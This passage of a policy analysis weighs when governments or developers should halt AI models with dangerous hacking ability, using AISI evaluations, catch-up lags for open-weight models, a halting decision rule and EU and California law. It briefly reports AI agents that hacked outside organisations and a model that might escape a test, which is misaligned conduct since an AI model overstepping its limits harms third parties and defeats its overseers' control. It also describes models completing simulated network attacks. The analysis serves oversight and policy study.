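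It is hard to date when a rival caught up, because results depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Someone with a weaker model might therefore get the same result by spending more on tokens, without waiting for a new release.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model with a dangerous ability makes that ability available to everyone, unlike a hosted rival with strong safeguards. For a halt, the lag between hosted and open-weight models therefore matters more than the lag between hosted rivals.

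AISI measures the lag by finding the hosted model whose results an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, does this with 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, at levels from technical beginner to expert, and separately with simulated networks, including the 32-step one. The table adds AISI's December result for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

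| Open-weight model | Hosted model it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | none; weaker than Sonnet 4.5 | 32-step network | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | 32-step network | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | three harder networks | nearly 5 months |

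AISI estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The July range is for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network. AISI trusts the short-task results more because it has many short tasks but only a few networks. When a model gets stuck on a network, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacks a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

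Kimi K3 fits the same range. In July it averaged 17 steps on the 32-step network, about the same as Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier. On exploits it was much further behind the best hosted models. A single figure for the lag hides such differences. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind, but it too was about general ability rather than hacking.

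In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, one had done so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new networks with better security. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network. K3.1 Pro's weights were released on 4 November, 148 days after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June.

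Ten attempts are too few to show that the two models are equally good. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent, and three in ten with a rate from 7 to 65 percent. The network tests also don't show whether K3.1 Pro can write exploits as well as Mythos 5, and Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in that skill. Still, an open-weight model now completes attacks that only the best hosted models could have completed in June.

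When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks.

Open-weight models can also make an ability cheaper. At the developers' own prices, a full attempt on the 32-step network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

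### Training on a rival's answers

Just as DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, a competitor can send a hosted model many requests, save the replies, and train its own model on them without needing the weights.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the catching up works this way. The White House science adviser accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5's answers, but a government's accusation against a foreign competitor is weak evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the best American models. That is plausible, because a model trained this way learns only from the answers its developer can collect, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. But Moonshot may also have put less work into K3's hacking ability.

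Moonshot's K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 three months later, although Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Moonshot could have used answers from Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, but its own research could also explain the improvement.

A halt stops competitors from collecting more of a model's answers, but they keep the ones they have saved. The longer a model has been on sale, the more of its ability they may already have copied, so a late halt may delay them less than one would expect from the dates alone. Restricting a model from the first day, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, gives competitors the fewest answers to learn from.

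### The time a halt buys

Suppose that another developer will match a model m months after its release, and that a complete and permanent halt of the model takes effect after D months. The halt then keeps the ability off the market for

B = m − D

months, or for no time at all if D is greater than m. A halt on the day of release buys m months, which is the most any halt of that model can buy.

For Mythos Preview, m depends on who is catching up. OpenAI had nearly caught up after about three months, judging by Irregular's benchmark. The first open-weight model took about seven months, counting from 7 April to the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. This assumes that a model that matches Mythos 5 also matches the slightly weaker Mythos Preview. Anthropic's estimate of at least six months was therefore probably too long for a hosted rival and about right for an open-weight one.

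Mythos 5 shows the effect of the halt delay. It was suspended in June, three days after its release. A permanent suspension from that date would have left 145 days before an open-weight model caught up. The actual suspension, which also covered Fable 5, lasted 18 days, so it could gain at most 18 days.

An order that covers several developers can gain more time, because the first rival to catch up ends the delay. Suppose each rival has a 10 percent chance of catching up in any given month, independently of the others. With one rival, the delay has an even chance of lasting at least 6.6 months. With four, that falls to 1.6 months. If the order also bound three of the four, it would return to 6.6 months. In 2026 an American order could have covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not Moonshot, so the open-weight lag would still have limited the delay.

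GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can complete Zero Energy will be available roughly between March and June 2027.

### Using the time to prepare

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, made the best-known argument about such periods in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first developer to reach a new ability needs a lot of money and computing power, but the cost of matching it then falls, so more and more people can afford it. Stopping that spread for good would require ever more intrusive control over computers and research. Toner therefore proposes using the time between an ability's first appearance and its general availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences.

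For software, the benefit of a delay can last after the delay ends. Once defenders have fixed a weakness and people have installed the update, the weakness stays fixed even when attackers get a better model. Most of the drawbacks end when the delay does. This difference is the main reason to think that a delay of even a few months is worthwhile.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders fix weaknesses. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model would let attackers use 1,000 weaknesses and that defenders fix 30 percent of the remaining ones each month. After one month 700 are left, after four months 240 and after seven months 82. Defenders fix 300 in the first month and only about 35 in the seventh, so a short delay gives much of the benefit of a longer one. If defenders fix only 5 percent a month, 815 are left after four months and 698 after seven, so the delay achieves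 little.

Project Glasswing suggests that well-equipped organisations can act quickly. In less than eight weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses, according to Anthropic. Mythos Preview does not account for all of these, and someone must still write an update for each weakness and everyone else must install it. Many small companies and public bodies are slow to install updates, and they are the most likely targets for a model that can attack only weakly defended networks.

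The partners made this progress because they could use the model. A complete halt would have left them with weaker tools while competing models caught up. When defenders can fix the danger, restricted access therefore adds more safety per month than a complete halt, as long as the selected organisations keep the model secure. A complete halt makes more sense if the model itself behaves dangerously or helps attackers much more than defenders.

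There are good objections to relying on such delays. The company decides who gets early access and who has to wait, and Anthropic's first partners included some of the largest technology companies in the world. If no defence can be ready before other models catch up, a delay only postpones the harm. Defenders may also not notice when other models have caught up. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, 34 days after the weights became available for anyone to download.

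## Does fast spread make a halt more urgent?

If AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro had justified a halt, the order would have come too late to reach most of the copies. Delays like this are the basis of an argument for halting fast-spreading models early:

1. As a model spreads, a halt either reaches a smaller share of its copies or disrupts more people.
2. Evidence that a model is dangerous takes time to collect.
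3. The faster a model spreads, the more people lose by waiting for that evidence.
4. So the faster a model spreads, the weaker the evidence on which a government or developer should halt it.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives a lawyer's version of this argument in defence of the US order of June 2026. It holds that a fast, sweeping suspension was the cautious choice because it stopped the export first and left the technical merits for later. Loveless finds this persuasive, but adds that export law has hardly begun to settle how serious a weakness must be to justify recalling a model, or who should decide.

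### Halting now or waiting a day

Suppose an authority must choose between halting a model today and waiting until tomorrow. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the model is dangerous;
- h is the harm from one day of use if it is dangerous;
- d is the lasting loss from copies that escape during that day if it is dangerous;
- c is the cost of halting it for a day if it is safe.

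On average, waiting costs p(h + d) and halting costs (1 − p)c. Halting now is therefore better when

p(h + d) > (1 − p)c

or, rearranged, when

p > c / (c + h + d)

The right-hand side is the lowest probability of danger that justifies a halt. h includes only the harm that the halt would prevent, so if it would stop a tenth of the misuse, h is a tenth of the daily harm.

A hypothetical model brings its users $5 million of benefits a day if it is safe. If it is dangerous, it does $10 million of net harm a day for 100 days after its release, until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exploits.

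If the model is hosted, an order stops all use and leaves no outside copies, so d is zero.

If the developer plans to publish the weights tomorrow, a halt means postponing publication. Nobody is using the weights yet, so h is zero. But publishing a dangerous model would lead to 100 days of harm that nobody could then prevent, so d is $1 billion.

A month after publication, an order to hosting sites and large cloud companies might stop 60 percent of ordinary use but only 10 percent of misuse, because people who intend misuse have kept their own copies. That makes c $3 million and h $1 million. Suppose one more day of downloads adds $1 million of lasting harm.

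| Situation | h, in $ million | d, in $ million | c, in $ million | Halt now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 10 | 0 | 5 | 33% |
| Open-weight model, the day before release | 0 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| The same model a month later | 1 | 1 | 3 | 60% |

If there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, the authority should block the release of the weights but leave the hosted model running. A month after publication, even a 50 percent chance would not justify the order. The exact figures don't matter much. If d before release were only a tenth as large, the threshold would still be below 5 percent.

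### Fast growth of a hosted model

If the hosted model's users double, h and c both double, and the threshold stays at 33 percent. So fast growth alone is not a reason to halt a hosted model on weaker evidence.

Growth can even raise the threshold, because people come to depend on the model. If twice as many users suffer three times the disruption, h is $20 million and c is $15 million, so the threshold rises to 43 percent.

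But growth makes waiting more expensive. At p = 50 percent, each day of waiting costs the original users $2.5 million more on average than a halt would. With twice as many users and no change in dependence, the difference is $5 million. Fast growth is therefore a good reason to investigate quickly.

Waiting can do lasting damage even with a hosted model, because the company may become less willing to withdraw it as more customers rely on it, as O'Brien and colleagues feared. Suppose each day of delay adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that a dangerous model stays on sale for its full 100 days. That makes d $1 million and lowers the threshold from 33 to 31 percent. The effect could be much larger for a model that people are very attached to, such as GPT-4o.

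### Why urgency can fall as copies spread

For an open-weight model, d is largest just before publication and shrinks as copies spread. A halt then becomes less urgent because it can prevent less harm, even though the model may be doing more harm than before.

How quickly d shrinks depends on who could misuse the model. If the danger comes from a few skilled attackers, most of them may have a copy within hours, but if it comes from many casual users, d can stay high for months. For example, only about 1 percent of gpt-oss-120b's recorded downloads came in its first week. Taking down an easy-to-use voice-cloning model after a month could still keep it from many people who would have tried it on a whim.

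A fast-rising download count is a poor signal for halting an open-weight model, because the count starts only after publication, when the best opportunity to halt it has passed. Before publication, the authority has to rely on the developer's announcements, tests of the model and the spread of similar models.

### A delay needs a test

The 0.5 percent threshold assumes that someone will learn enough during a one-day delay to keep a dangerous model's weights private. Otherwise, postponing publication doesn't save the $1 billion. If nobody is testing the model, the authority faces the same choice with the same numbers the next day, and a short delay can turn into a permanent ban that nobody has properly considered.

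Suppose instead that a test takes n days and detects a dangerous model with probability q, and that the developer publishes the weights if the model passes. Postponing publication for the test is worthwhile when

p × q × d > (1 − p) × n × c

For a four-day test that catches half of all dangerous models, the threshold is 3.8 percent. If the test takes 30 days, the threshold rises to 23 percent. Both figures would be higher if the test sometimes flagged safe models as dangerous.

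Fast, reliable testing lets an authority act on a weaker suspicion. That is a strong reason to give testers the weights well before publication, as Moonshot could have done with Kimi K3. Users lose almost nothing if the tests run before the developer was going to publish anyway.

### What a count of users leaves out

Counts of users and downloads often measure attention more than use, because many people try a new model when it is in the news. For a hosted model, an authority can ask the developer for better measures, such as tokens per customer or the number of blocked requests. For downloaded weights, even a perfect count of copies would not show which owners are dangerous.

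A model with fewer users can also do more expected harm if the harm it risks is severe enough. Suppose a popular chatbot has 100 million users and does an average of one cent of harm per user per day, or $1 million a day in total. A specialised biology model has only 1,000 users, but each has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a $10 billion disaster. Its expected harm is $10 million a day, ten times the chatbot's.

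California's governor similarly warned in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so (Newsom, 2024).

A model can be dangerous even before anyone outside the developer uses it. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and it's unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. Counting customers would not help decide whether to halt such a model.

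A model often spreads quickly because it is useful, so rapid spread also brings benefits. The rule includes these benefits in c, and they also reduce the net harm from a dangerous model. But popularity is weak evidence of benefit, since users in OpenAI's trial liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. Most of the benefits would still come after a delay of a few days, though a security team under attack may need the better model immediately.

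### The case for publishing weights

The best argument for open release is that no company or government can take a model away from people who have their own copy. One order took Fable 5 away from everyone, on evidence that outsiders could not check. People with their own copy can also keep their data private, stay with a version they have tested, and go on using it if the developer goes out of business. Researchers can study the weights directly and find faults that the developer missed or chose not to discuss.

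Defenders of open release also point out that only the harm a new model adds is relevant. If people can already download an equally capable model, another release adds little. In the invented example, that might reduce d from $1 billion to $20 million and raise the threshold from 0.5 to 20 percent.

Their best reply to the rule itself is that a threshold of 0.5 percent would stop almost every release, because hardly any developer could show that its model is more than 99.5 percent certain to be safe. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits lost to an unnecessary delay.

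This is a convincing case against delaying most open releases, which add little to what people can already download. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, because people can't yet download anything comparable and publishing too early does the most harm. Judging by AISI's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably such a release. A two-week test before publication would have preserved nearly all the benefits of open weights.

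### Reach in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses reach to help decide which general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many kinds of task, need closer supervision. It sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model can get that status because of its capabilities or because the European Commission designates it. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

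For a designation, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. In the original text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the first five concern the model itself:

- its number of parameters;
- its training data;
- the computation used for training;
- the kinds of input and output it handles;
- its test results.

The other two concern the model's spread. The first is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes that it does once the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The second is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold.

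When a model passes 10,000 business users, the Commission still has to decide whether to give it systemic-risk status. That status obliges the developer to assess and reduce the model's risks, but it does not lead to a halt.

As worded, the criterion counts businesses that have access to the model, whether or not they use it. A new model in a service with 10,000 European business customers could therefore meet the criterion on its first day. But an open-weight model that people can download without an account may have no registered users. The criterion therefore works best for hosted models, which a halt can still reach, and may miss open-weight models that a halt cannot reach.

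A developer could also try to keep its user count down, for example by selling through other companies that register the customers themselves. It would gain little from this under the present Act, because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds and the presumption based on training doesn't depend on the number of users. If 10,000 users triggered an automatic halt, developers would have a much stronger reason to manipulate the count, and competitors might create fake accounts to inflate it.

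### The EU's power to recall a model

The power to halt a model is in a different part of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". It sets no minimum number of users. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial copy with the Act's definitions added, supplying a model free of charge in the course of business also counts as making it available. Publishing weights for free therefore does not by itself exempt a company from the rules.

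As worded, the article requires more evidence for some lesser measures than for a recall. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall contains no such condition, so the Commission might be able to act before completing an evaluation, though a court could well expect good evidence for such a severe step.

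*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes recall as the most extreme step in a sequence that starts with requests for information and continues with evaluations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

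Although Article 93 refers to requests, few developers would refuse one lightly, because the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion.

The power took effect on 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms. Amendments to the Act had come into force six days earlier, but the Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 93. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, shows that they did not change Article 51 either.

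The amendments did give the AI Office new powers over products that developers build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. With some exceptions, the Office can now withdraw or recall these too. If a national authority asks it to investigate a product, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. That delay could be tolerable for a minor fault in a hosted product, but it would be far too long for open weights.

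The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could speed up detection.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have recalled any model so far.

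Staffing may limit how fast the authority can act. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Christoph cites a recommendation to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A short-staffed office means a larger n in the rule for testing before release, so the authority needs a stronger suspicion to justify holding a model back.

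An EU recall of a hosted model could work much as Italy's block of ChatGPT did, but a recall of an open-weight model would leave the downloaded copies in place. European lawmakers recognised this difference when they banned systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. They wrote in the introduction to the amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), that a developer's duty to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable for its system, taking into account whether the release was open-source.

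### California's vetoed shutdown duty

Two years earlier, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had also tied a shutdown duty to what the developer controlled. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million, and some expensive derivatives of them, regardless of how many users they had.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives wherever they were under the developer's control. A developer that had published its weights could have met this duty by switching off its own servers, even if thousands of outside copies kept running.

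The bill also required developers to consider how shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power and health services. They had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would order a shutdown, which could save a good deal of time in an emergency.

A separate duty would have required companies that run very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have reached some copies outside the developer's control. But a cluster counted only if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second, which takes tens of thousands of accelerators like Nvidia's H100. A small company running Kimi K3 on twenty such accelerators would have been far below the threshold.

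For open-weight models, the bill's release rule mattered more than its shutdown duty. Before making a model available, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain attacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. The rule would therefore have applied just before publication, when stopping a dangerous open-weight model prevents the most harm.

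Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. That deadline would have been useful for a hosted model, but outsiders made compressed versions of DeepSeek R1 within hours of its release.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. The message contains no objection to the shutdown duty.
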